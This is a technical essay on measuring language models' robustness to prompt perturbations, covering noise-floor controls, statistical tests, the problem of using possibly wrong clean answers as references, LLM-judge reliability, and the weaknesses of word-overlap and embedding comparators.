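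Small shifts almost disappear in the excess because it squares them. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question with "yes" 60 per cent of the time, and an alteration lowers this to 50 per cent. The mismatch rate is 50 per cent and the two floors are 48 and 50 per cent, so the excess over their average is only 1 point. If "yes" is correct, accuracy has fallen by 10 points. Accuracy therefore can change by more than the excess, although it can't change by more than the raw mismatch rate. For yes/no questions, it can't change by more than the square root of the excess, here √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 points.

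Deterministic software brings both floors to zero, but it can make a tiny shift look large. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer at temperature 0 changes from "yes" to "no" every time, and the mismatch rate for this prompt is 100 per cent with no noise to subtract. With sampling, the excess would be 0.04 of a percentage point. The 100 per cent figure is relevant to users of a product that runs at temperature 0, because they would see the answer change, but it is a poor measure of how far the alteration moved the model's probabilities.

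### Tests that include a same-prompt control

Some testing tools can already measure the noise floor. *Perturbations* lists H2O alterations, including a "Copy Perturbator" that returns the prompt unchanged, which H2O.ai recommends as a baseline or control. SCORE, a benchmark summarised in *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), runs each prompt five times at temperature 0.7 alongside its tests with altered prompts. Repeated runs like these can serve as a noise floor only for tests at the same temperature.

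*LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool for comparing models' texts. One mode repeats a prompt unchanged, and another makes small alterations and reports how many words the new answer shares with the original. Adding a full stop left an overlap of 33 per cent, lower than the 41 per cent left by adding "step by step". Without the overlap between repeated runs of the original prompt as a control, readers cannot tell whether either alteration had any effect.

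In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (2026), Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow apply a same-prompt control on a larger scale. They test 11 models on material built from 420 invented IT problems. The models summarise support cases and chats, answer questions from documents and extract details into a fixed form. The researchers make five categories of change to the prompts: general changes such as typos, punctuation and paraphrases; changes to the order of sections; changes of output format; and two kinds of language change. For the control, they call each model twice with the identical prompt, using temperature 0 and a fixed seed where the model allows it. They run everything five times.

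GPT-4.1 acts as the comparator and rates the similarity of the two answers from 1 to 3. The *content delta* is the share of pairs rated below 3. For those pairs only, the researchers also score each answer's quality, for example its completeness and its faithfulness to the source material. The *quality delta* is the share of those pairs in which at least one quality score differs. The two combine as

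overall score = 1 − (content delta × quality delta)

In Bogavelli and colleagues' example, 50 of 100 pairs differ in content and 15 of those 50 also differ in quality, so the score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85. The product 0.5 × 0.3 is the share of all pairs that differ in both, 15 per cent.

A better answer to the perturbed prompt lowers the score as much as a worse one. Yet the abstract states that minor perturbations "reduce performance by up to 40 percentage points". This appears to refer to Llama 3.1 8B, whose score falls from 92.80 on identical prompts to 53.40 when the input and output languages differ. That drop is a loss of consistency, and we can't tell from the overall score how much of it was a loss of quality.

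On average, the models score 94.32 out of 100 on identical prompts and 85.51 on prompts with general perturbations. They therefore lose 5.68 points even when the prompt doesn't change, which is about 39 per cent of the 14.49 points they lose when it does. The table gives the same calculation for five of the models.

| Model | Points lost, identical prompts | Points lost, general perturbations | Ratio |
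|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 6.73 | 9.32 | 72% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 6.46 | 11.79 | 55% |
| GPT 4.1 | 4.69 | 9.93 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.20 | 23.85 | 30% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.68 | 7.51 | 22% |
| Average of all 11 models | 5.68 | 14.49 | 39% |

The control changes which model looks most robust. Ministral 3 8B scores highest under general perturbations, at 92.49 against 90.68 for GPT 5.2. But Ministral's score is 5.83 points lower than on identical prompts, while GPT 5.2's is only 2.59 points lower, the smallest drop of any model. A tester predicting what users will experience would care more about Ministral's greater overall consistency, while one checking whether typos and rewordings cause trouble would care more about GPT 5.2's smaller drop.

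The ratio is only a guide, because the two losses aren't additive. The control measures how much answers to the clean prompt vary, but answers to the perturbed prompt may vary more or less. The score also depends on GPT-4.1's ratings, which may differ between identical requests. The ratio therefore doesn't establish that 72 per cent of GPT 5.2's changes were random and that the alterations caused the rest. Bogavelli and colleagues caution that some of the differences they observed could be sampling noise.

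### When a rerun is not a strict enough control

A rerun is the right control for the claim that altering a prompt has some effect, but a claim about a particular kind of alteration requires a stricter control, such as a paraphrase. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, and the model's answer changed in 14.9 per cent of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer in 14.1 per cent. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first does not by itself show that the model is sensitive to gender.

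The paraphrase rate reflects both run-to-run variation and the model's general sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues match the paraphrase to the alteration under study by changing a similar share of the tokens, so that a difference in effect isn't just due to one edit being larger. They also consider repeated runs of the unaltered prompt and suggest that a targeted effect should probably exceed the variation between those runs too.

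Some effects remain under a stricter control. Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias when they had models guess people's occupations from short biographies. They also found that comparing the probabilities a model gives to each option detects effects much better than the flip rate. For example, the flip rate misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, because "yes" is still the most probable answer.

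### Testing one alteration to one prompt

Average rates say little about whether a given alteration affects a given prompt, for which a tester needs repeated answers to both versions. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this into a formal test called *distribution-based perturbation analysis*. The hypothesis to reject is that both prompts have the same distribution of answers. The test has five steps:

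1. Sample k answers to the clean prompt and k answers to the perturbed prompt.
2. Convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity of pairs of answers. The set P₀ contains the similarities between clean answers. The set P₁ contains the similarities between each clean answer and each perturbed answer. With k = 20, P₀ has 190 values and P₁ has 400.
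3. Measure how much the two sets differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(P₀‖M) + ½KL(P₁‖M). Here M is the average of the two distributions, and KL(A‖B) = Σ A log(A/B) measures how far A departs from B. The result, ω, is the effect size.
4. Pool all 2k answers, deal them at random into two groups of k, and recompute ω as if the groups were the clean and perturbed answers. Do this B times.
5. Count the random deals in which ω is at least as large as the observed value. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B).

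If the alteration had no effect, it doesn't matter which answers came from which prompt, and the observed ω should be typical of the values from step 4. If 12 of 999 random shuffles reach the observed value, the p-value is 13/1,000 = 0.013. Shuffling the answers requires no more model calls. Shuffling the similarities instead would be invalid, because similarities that share an answer are not independent.

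The random deals are necessary because ω is above zero even when nothing has changed. Rauba and colleagues put a healthcare question to nine models, then added an instruction to act in a certain role. They expected the answers to change for roles such as comedian or child, but not for medical roles. For GPT-4, "doctor" gave an ω of 0.22, which was not significant, and "comedian" gave 0.32, with a p-value below 0.001. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the four other roles, two had a significant effect on GPT-4 and three on GPT-3.5.

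Because the smaller models' results did not follow this pattern, Rauba and colleagues conclude that those models are less robust. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception in their table, with no significant results for medical roles and three for other roles. Testing eight roles per model also increases the chance of a false positive. For such cases they recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With eight roles, that gives about 0.006, so p-values reported only as below 0.05 or 0.01 might not pass.

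A small p-value is evidence that the distribution of meanings moved, as far as the embedding can represent meaning, but not that the answers got worse. With enough samples, an alteration that raised a model's rate of correct answers from 80 to 100 per cent would also produce a small p-value, as would a harmless but systematic change, such as consistently longer replies. Even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant if the sample is large enough.

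A large p-value means only that the test detected no shift, and the test can miss some shifts no matter how many samples are drawn. In the last row of the table of invented cases, the clean prompt yields two answers equally often and the perturbed prompt always yields the first. A clean answer matches another clean answer half the time and a perturbed answer just as often, so P₀ and P₁ are practically the same and ω is close to zero. The test misses the change because it never compares perturbed answers with each other, as it does clean ones. If the tester swapped the two prompts, P₀ would contain only perfect matches and the change would be obvious.

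## What happens when the clean answer is wrong?

A tester without labels doesn't know which clean answers are wrong, and there may be many. In the metamorphic tests by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, the clean answer disagreed with the label about 37 per cent of the time. A wrong clean answer can distort the score in three ways. If the model repeats its error on the perturbed prompt, the answers match and the tester gives full credit for a wrong answer. If the model corrects the error, the tester records a failure, just as ServiceNow's quality delta counts an improvement as a change. If the model gives a different wrong answer, the tester also records a failure, although accuracy hasn't changed.

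On these prompts, a model can score well only by giving the same wrong answer again. This affects inaccurate models more, because they have more errors to repeat, so the scores may not rank models in the right order.

### A reversed ranking

Suppose a tester compares two models on questions with exactly one correct answer, using one perturbed version of each question and a comparator that makes no mistakes. Model X answers 60 per cent of the clean prompts correctly and has a mismatch rate of 2 per cent. Model Y answers 90 per cent correctly. Perturbing the questions changes 2 per cent of Y's answers from right to wrong, 4 per cent from wrong to right, and 1 per cent from one wrong answer to another, so Y's mismatch rate is 7 per cent.

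| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers right | 60% | 90% |
| Agreement with the clean answer | 98% | 93% |
| Perturbed answers right | 58–62% | 92% |
| Same wrong answer both times | 38–40% | 5% |

X scores five points higher than Y on agreement. But accuracy can't change by more than the mismatch rate, so X answers at most 62 per cent of the perturbed prompts correctly, 30 points fewer than Y. X also does worse if the tester counts only the questions a model answers correctly both times, with at most 60 per cent compared with Y's 88 per cent.

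The six possible outcomes for a pair of answers explain the reversal. Agreement is the share of pairs that are both right and the same, plus the share of repeated errors. Accuracy on the perturbed prompts is the share that are both right and the same, plus harmless variation and repairs. Subtracting one from the other gives

agreement − perturbed accuracy = repeated errors − repairs − harmless variation

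For Y, this is 93 − 92 = 5 − 4 − 0. For X, repeated errors make up 38 to 40 of the 98 points of agreement.

A developer who tuned a model to raise its agreement could therefore make it less accurate. If Y had repeated its original mistake on the 4 per cent of questions where it recovered, its agreement would have risen from 93 to 97 per cent, while its accuracy on the perturbed prompts would have fallen from 92 to 88 per cent. The upper limit on average accuracy, 1 − (mismatch rate / 2), also ranks the wrong model higher, at 99 per cent for X and 96.5 per cent for Y.

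### Older definitions from adversarial learning

Researchers in adversarial learning, who study how small deliberate changes to an input can fool a classifier, faced the same choice of reference years earlier. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, h the classifier's prediction and c the correct label. The definitions differ in what they compare the new prediction with:

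| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

In each case, the risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one altered version, within a set distance, that meets the condition. Prediction-change risk is therefore the worst-case counterpart of the mismatch rate, which averages over the alterations the tester tried.

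The prediction-change definition doesn't involve c, so researchers can apply it without labels. Many papers used it, including the 2014 work by Szegedy and colleagues that helped popularize the subject. Diochnos and colleagues point out that it coincides with the error-region definition if the classifier gets the original inputs right (initial correctness) and a small alteration leaves the correct label unchanged (truth proximity). The corrupted-instance definition needs only truth proximity to coincide with the error-region definition. Both assumptions are reasonable when the classifier gets the original pictures right and the alterations are too slight for people to notice, but they do not hold in general. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition as the default.

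An invented example shows the effect of not requiring the classifier's initial answer to be correct. Suppose the correct rule is "positive if feature 1 is present", but the classifier has learned "positive if features 1 and 2 are both present". Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on rules of this type. The classifier wrongly labels an input with only feature 1 as negative. Adding feature 2 changes its prediction to positive, which is correct. Under the prediction-change definition, this is a successful attack. Under the error-region definition, the input was already a failure before anyone altered it, because the allowed distance includes zero, and it still counts as one after the prediction is corrected.

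Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate errors that were there from the start from errors that an alteration can cause:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of original inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a small alteration can push across the boundary between its two predictions. Their sum is the robust error. If we treat the tester's single alteration as the worst one, the robust error is 10 + 2 = 12 per cent for Y and between 40 and 42 per cent for X, so the models are now in the right order. Repairs and moves between wrong answers have no effect, because the natural error already includes every input that the model got wrong before the alteration.

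The same paper gives a toy example in which the most stable classifier is useless. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label alternates between negative and positive in narrow strips, each as wide as the largest alteration the attacker can make. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a boundary error of zero but a natural error of 50 per cent, so its robust error is 50 per cent. A perfect classifier has a natural error of zero, but its boundary error is 100 per cent because the attacker can push every input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100 per cent.

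The perfect classifier does poorly here because its prediction on the altered input is scored against the original label. Its prediction changes only where the correct label does, so its risk would be zero under the error-region definition. The constant classifier does well under prediction change because that definition ignores whether the original prediction was correct.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues nevertheless found a use for comparing a classifier with itself. Their training method, TRADES, minimises the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the prediction for the original input is from the label. The second measures how far the prediction for the altered input is from the prediction for the original, and it needs no label. In the toy example, putting nearly all the weight on the second term produces the constant classifier, while putting nearly all of it on the first produces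 the perfect one. TRADES balanced the two terms and won a 2018 competition on adversarial images that drew about 2,000 submissions. The comparison was useful because the labels in the first term kept pushing the predictions for the original inputs towards the correct answers.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

The reversed ranking would be a curiosity if alterations seldom improved a model's answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured gains and losses separately in eight models. They used up to 500 questions from each of four sets:

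- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects;
- GPQA Diamond, 190 difficult multiple-choice questions in science;
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions with open-ended answers;
- SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions.

They placed about 21,000 characters of pseudo-words in front of each question. These were random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", which contain no information about the answer and so leave the correct answer unchanged. They switched the models' reasoning off or, where that was impossible, used its lowest setting. GPT-5.4 mini graded the models' answers against the labels.

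Each model answered every question 20 times without pseudo-words and 20 times with them, twice for each of ten different texts. Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i. The two main measures are

instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = average fall over the 10 per cent of questions with the largest falls

If accuracy rises from 20 to 80 per cent on one question and falls from 80 to 20 per cent on another, average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 60 per cent.

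Both measures would be above zero even if the pseudo-words had no effect. When a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy on two sets of 20 runs differs by about 13 points on average. To estimate this noise, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang draw mock groups at random from the runs without pseudo-words, treat some of them as if they came from altered prompts, and compute both measures. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the averages from the observed values. The correction is often large. For GPT-5.5 on SimpleQA, it lowers instability from 6.1 to 2.4 per cent.

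The correction may remove too much. True instability can't be smaller than the change in average accuracy, yet OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a corrected instability of 1.2 per cent on GPQA, where its accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The researchers also estimated worst-tail degradation a second way, using half the runs to find the worst 10 per cent of questions and the other half to measure the fall. This gave a higher figure than the main method in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and question set.

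Average accuracy moved by one point or less in 21 of the 32 combinations. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning, with instability of 1.4 to 4.9 per cent. The table shows five of the eight models on GPQA.

| Model | Accuracy without pseudo-words | Accuracy with pseudo-words | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.0% | 69.8% | 3.0% | 7.7% |
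| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | 64.4% | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | 61.3% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | 65.7% | 13.6% | 21.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | 47.7% | 11.3% | 53.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability in the study, 13.6 per cent, but its accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Instability is the sum of the gains and losses in accuracy, and the change in accuracy is their difference. The gains were therefore about 11 points, or (13.6 + 8.5) / 2, and the losses about 2.5 points, or (13.6 − 8.5) / 2, so roughly four fifths of the instability came from gains. This split is approximate because of the noise correction. Without the correction, gains make up about three quarters.

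A tester who used Gemini's clean answers as the reference would have recorded all of this as fragility. If the chance of a correct answer changes from s to t, one clean run and one perturbed run differ in correctness with probability s(1 − t) + t(1 − s), which is at least |t − s|. The mismatch rate is therefore at least as high as the instability. Agreement would have been at most about 86 per cent, so the model would have appeared to lose at least about 14 points when it had gained 8.5.

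With the pseudo-words, Gemini rose from sixth to second place among the eight models in accuracy on GPQA, 4.4 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, which had the lowest instability. Gemini's changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang split its runs into two halves and computed the change for each question in each half, and the two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.85. They do not explain why meaningless text helps on some questions, leaving that to future work.

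Mistral Large 3 was almost as unstable as Gemini, but its losses of about 7 points outweighed its gains of about 4. On the 10 per cent of questions where its accuracy fell most, the average drop was 53 points. Comparing each model's answers only with its answers to the clean prompts would make the two models look similarly fragile, even though the alteration improved Gemini's accuracy overall and reduced Mistral's.

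Putting pseudo-words in front of a question changed GPT-5.4's answer from wrong to right in one case and from right to wrong in another. The first question was which of the listed vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, on the clean prompt and E, the correct answer, with the pseudo-words. The second question was 22 / 2 + 9. On the clean prompt, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then worked out 20 in its explanation and switched to the correct option. With the pseudo-words, it added 11 and 9 to get 19 and kept that answer. Both changes count as errors when the clean answer is used as ground truth.

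#### When low accuracy looks like stability

GPT-4.1 had an instability of 1.0 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, where its accuracy was 3.8 per cent, and 4.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was 78 per cent. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang warn that the lower instability may partly reflect a floor effect, because a model that is nearly always wrong has few correct answers to lose. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1 could have lost at most 3.8 points. Its average accuracy barely changed, so its gains must have roughly matched its losses, and its instability could not have exceeded about 7.6 per cent however sensitive it was.

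The mismatch rate has no such ceiling, because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect instability. A model that gives a new wrong answer each time looks stable by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's measure but fragile by the mismatch rate, while a model that repeats the same wrong answer looks stable by both.

#### Predicting repairs without labels

The study's results suggest that it is hard to predict which mismatches are repairs without labelling anything. The questions that improved or worsened were mostly different for different models, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The researchers also estimated each model's uncertainty on a question from how evenly its clean answers split between right and wrong. This estimate had a modest rank correlation of 0.21 with the size of the change but almost none with its direction.

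The main results are for models that answer with little or no reasoning, and reasoning made the answers more stable. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 per cent and raised its accuracy from 78.0 to 81.2 per cent. For GPT-5.4, a low level of reasoning removed much of the instability, although some questions still showed large falls at the highest level. Besides long stretches of gibberish, web pages, unrelated questions with answers, and pseudo-word texts of only ten tokens also caused instability.

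### When a judge receives a wrong reference

So far we have assumed that the comparator only checks whether two answers agree. A language model used as the comparator may also have relevant information from its training. A wrong reference can then lead it to a wrong judgment, or it can ignore the reference and rely on that information.

On the MT-Bench benchmark, a language model grades other models' answers, using reference answers written by GPT-4 for subjects such as mathematics. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked the references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the reference drops a minus sign, gets 0 and concludes that there is no triangle.

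The researchers corrected these references and added 160 questions on business and finance, with reference answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts graded each of the 1,200 responses. After removing the 13 per cent on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, the researchers formed 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. Five of the models then judged which response in each pair was correct. They did so without a reference, with their own answer to the question as the reference, and with the human reference.

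The table measures agreement between judges and analysts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It separates questions the judge itself answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| Judge | Own answer right: no reference | Own answer right: own reference | Own answer right: human reference | Own answer wrong: no reference | Own answer wrong: own reference | Own answer wrong: human reference |
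|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did better when given its own correct answer as the reference. No judge did better when given its own wrong answer, and four did worse, with kappa falling by 0.04 to 0.14. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.86 on the questions it got right and 0.16 on those it got wrong. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.10, and every judge's ranges with and without the wrong answer overlap, so the table is stronger evidence that a wrong reference is useless than that it does harm. When judges graded one response at a time, their own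 wrong answers lowered agreement for three judges and raised it for two.

An average over all questions can hide this weakness if the judge answers most of them correctly. The weakness is most serious on hard questions, where a clean answer is also most likely to be wrong. The human references removed most of the difference between questions a judge could answer and those it couldn't. The small Qwen model using human references agreed better with the analysts overall than GPT-4o using model-written references.

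Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges wrong references and references unrelated to the question. The judges often rejected correct responses when the reference was wrong, but not when it was unrelated. A slightly wrong reference can therefore be worse than an irrelevant one or none at all. A wrong clean answer will usually be harmful in this way, because it addresses the question and may be mostly right. The judges also tended to accept their own incorrect responses more readily than those of other models, especially when the reference was their own answer. A robustness test in which one model writes both answers and judges them could have this bias too.

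Sometimes a judge detected that the reference was wrong and did not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judges for this behaviour on four sets of factual questions. It replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and instructed the judges to grade strictly against the reference provided. Each judge was given one response that matched the true answer, which it was supposed to reject, and one that matched the false reference, which it was supposed to accept.

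GPT-4o's grading accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when it was given incorrect references drawn at random from answers of the same type. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0 to 36.2 per cent. The most common failure was rejecting a response that agreed with the false reference. The falls were mostly smaller when the incorrect reference was plausible, as a model's own errors tend to be, but GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ still fell from 99.1 to 77.1 per cent. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets, although the paper describes the drop as substantial for all judges.

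When Lee and colleagues gave a judge a false reference that matched its own mistaken belief, the judge followed it almost as reliably as a correct one. In a robustness test, a judge that shares the tested model's misconception will therefore credit a repeated error, while a judge without that misconception may reject it. The score then measures neither pure agreement nor accuracy, and changing the judge can change it even if the model's answers stay the same. A judge like GPT-5, which nearly always follows the reference, avoids this problem, but the three effects of a wrong clean answer then fully affect the score.

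A tester could label a small sample of answers and use it to correct for errors in the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if an automatic judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The proof concerns judges, but a model's clean answers are only as accurate as the model itself, so a tester should probably not expect larger savings from using them as the reference.

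## Can a program tell a new wording from a new answer?

Two answers can share almost no words and mean the same thing, or differ by a single "not" and contradict each other. The comparator has to tell these cases apart, and its errors affect the mismatch rate. Counting equivalent answers as a mismatch makes the model look less robust than it is, while missing a contradiction makes it look more robust.

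### Four kinds of harmless variation

Two acceptable answers to the same request can differ in four ways:

- **New wording.** Asked how long a war lasted, a model answers "fifty years" once and "50 years" the next time.
- **More or less detail.** Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it answers "Charles Darwin", then "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859".
- **Another valid choice.** Asked to name a country that borders France, it answers "Spain", then "Italy".
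- **Another defensible judgement.** Asked to sum up a hotel review that praises the room and complains about the noise, it answers "mostly positive", then "mixed".

A comparator that compared meanings perfectly would match "fifty years" with "50 years". Whether it should match the two answers about Darwin depends on the task. The date doesn't matter to someone who only wanted the author, but omitting a side effect from a drug trial summary could matter a great deal.

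"Spain" and "Italy" do not mean the same thing, and neither do "mostly positive" and "mixed", so a perfect test of equivalence would report a difference in both cases. To recognise these differences as harmless, a program has to check each answer against the question, and for that it needs to know which answers are right and wrong, which the tester hoped to avoid. Many of the false alarms in relation extraction likewise arose because one text had several correct labels. *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* (Mille, Dhole and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that in tasks such as summarization, so many outputs are correct that you can't tell from a changed output whether the change was wanted or whether it improved the text.

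### Why repeated runs do not remove all of it

Subtracting the noise floor removes harmless variation that also occurs between two runs of the same prompt, but not a systematic shift from one good answer to another. Suppose a model always answers "Summarise this report" with one sentence and "Could you give me a summary of this report?" with a paragraph. Both summaries are good, but the comparator treats them as different. Two runs of either prompt match, so both noise floors are zero, and subtracting them leaves the mismatch rate at 100 per cent.

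A partial shift has a similar effect. If the alteration lowers the share of short summaries from 80 to 20 per cent, the mismatch rate is 68 per cent and each floor is 32 per cent. The 36-point difference is entirely harmless, and further runs would only make the estimate of it more precise.

Sometimes the wording changes because the prompts require it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 12 templates for the same multiple-choice questions. One template requires the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", another requires "Option [choice]", and some number the options instead of lettering them. A model that follows these instructions gives a different string for each template on every run, even if it always picks the same option.

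### Comparators that count words

*Exact match* checks whether two strings are identical, often after a clean-up that converts them to lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces. It treats "fifty years" and "50 years" as different answers. It seldom treats conflicting answers as the same, but this can happen when the clean-up removes a decimal point and turns "1.5 million" into "15 million".

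In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how many correct answers exact match misses. Volunteers wrote 6,191 riddles in 51 languages, each with a short reference answer, and the researchers ran 28 model configurations on nearly all of them. Native speakers scored more than half of the responses, and simple rules and two judge models scored most of the rest. Exact match missed about 47 per cent of the answers that were ultimately counted as correct. It generally undercounted weaker models more, and it also affected the ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking placing fifth under exact match but third after the review. The riddles favoured exact match, because their writers aimed for a single, very short answer.

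The exact formula for *word error rate*, which Amazon's tools use for open-ended text, is

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the reference

If the clean answer is "The meeting starts at noon" and the perturbed answer is "The meeting begins at midday", two of the five words need replacing, so the rate is 2/5 = 0.4. If the perturbed answer is "The meeting starts at three", only one word needs replacing and the rate is 0.2. By this measure, the answer with the wrong time is half as far from the clean answer as the harmless rewording is.

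*Word overlap* ignores the order of the words and counts how many the two answers share. Its usual form is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer A + words in answer B)

"Fifty years" and "50 years" share one word, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) regards "The early Polish state" and "Poland" as the same answer, but they score 0. F1 also ignores word order, so two different answers, "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Caesar killed Brutus", score a perfect 1.

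The table applies both formulas to six short pairs, chosen to be difficult. It ignores capital letters and punctuation, and F1 also ignores articles.

| Clean answer | Perturbed answer | Same answer? | Word error rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting starts at noon | The meeting begins at midday | yes | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Fifty years | 50 years | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | yes | 5.00 | 0.33 |
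| The meeting starts at noon | The meeting starts at three | no | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| The horse is white | The horse is not white | no | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Brutus killed Caesar | Caesar killed Brutus | no | 0.67 | 1.00 |

F1, which should be higher for more similar answers, is higher for every conflicting pair than for every equivalent pair, so no threshold can sort the pairs correctly. Word error rate, which should be lower for more similar answers, does little better.

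The "Paris" pair also shows that word error rate depends on which answer is the reference. The rate is 5 when the one-word answer is the reference (five insertions over one word) and 0.83 when the six-word answer is (five deletions over six words). A model can therefore look much less robust just because its answer to the clean prompt is short.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding-based comparator counts two answers as matching if the cosine similarity of their embeddings reaches a chosen threshold. This helps with synonyms, but *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists changes that a single embedding can miss: swapping who did what to whom, attaching a description to the wrong noun, and adding or moving a negation.

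*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between a long sentence beginning "However, additional funding may be available in Fiscal Year 2001" and the same sentence with "very well" inserted before "be available". Negating one of the sentences gave a similarity of 0.98, so any threshold low enough to accept the harmless insertion would also accept the negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) discusses the same weakness with "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", and explains that the usual notion of similarity mainly reflects the topic, which both sentences share.

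Embedding comparisons also mark equivalent answers as different. The comparator in the metamorphic tests by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni often failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply. Lowering the similarity threshold would fix some of these errors but would also accept more contradictions.

Long answers make the problem worse, because one changed fact has little effect on the overall similarity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, warn that a perturbed answer can stay similar overall to the clean one while changing a medical condition, a number or the conclusion. To train more robust models, they therefore split both answers into segments, pair up the segments and penalise the pairs that differ most. A tester could similarly report the score of the worst-matching segment alongside the average.

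A relative of this comparator, BERTScore, matches individual words by their embeddings. *Precision* measures how well the words of the new text match the reference, *recall* measures the reverse, and the *F-measure* combines them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cut off the ends of human-written news summaries and scored what was left against ten other human summaries of the same article. The F-measure didn't fall as it should have, because precision rose as recall fell. When they cut translations that differed from their references by only a few words, every metric detected the cuts. A robustness test should therefore detect a truncated answer that otherwise repeats the clean one, but may miss the truncation if the model has also reworded the rest.

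He and colleagues do not list negation as a blind spot, but a metric passes their test if its score falls steadily as they negate more sentences. A comparator with a threshold faces a much harder test, because a single "not" must push the score below that threshold.

### Two-way entailment

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers train classifiers to judge this, and a comparator can run one in both directions to check whether two answers entail each other. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) states the usual rule for sorting many answers into groups. A new answer joins an existing group only if it and the group's representative entail each other. Otherwise it starts a new group. This produces the separate groups that the noise-floor calculation requires, although the result can depend on the order in which the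 program processes the answers.

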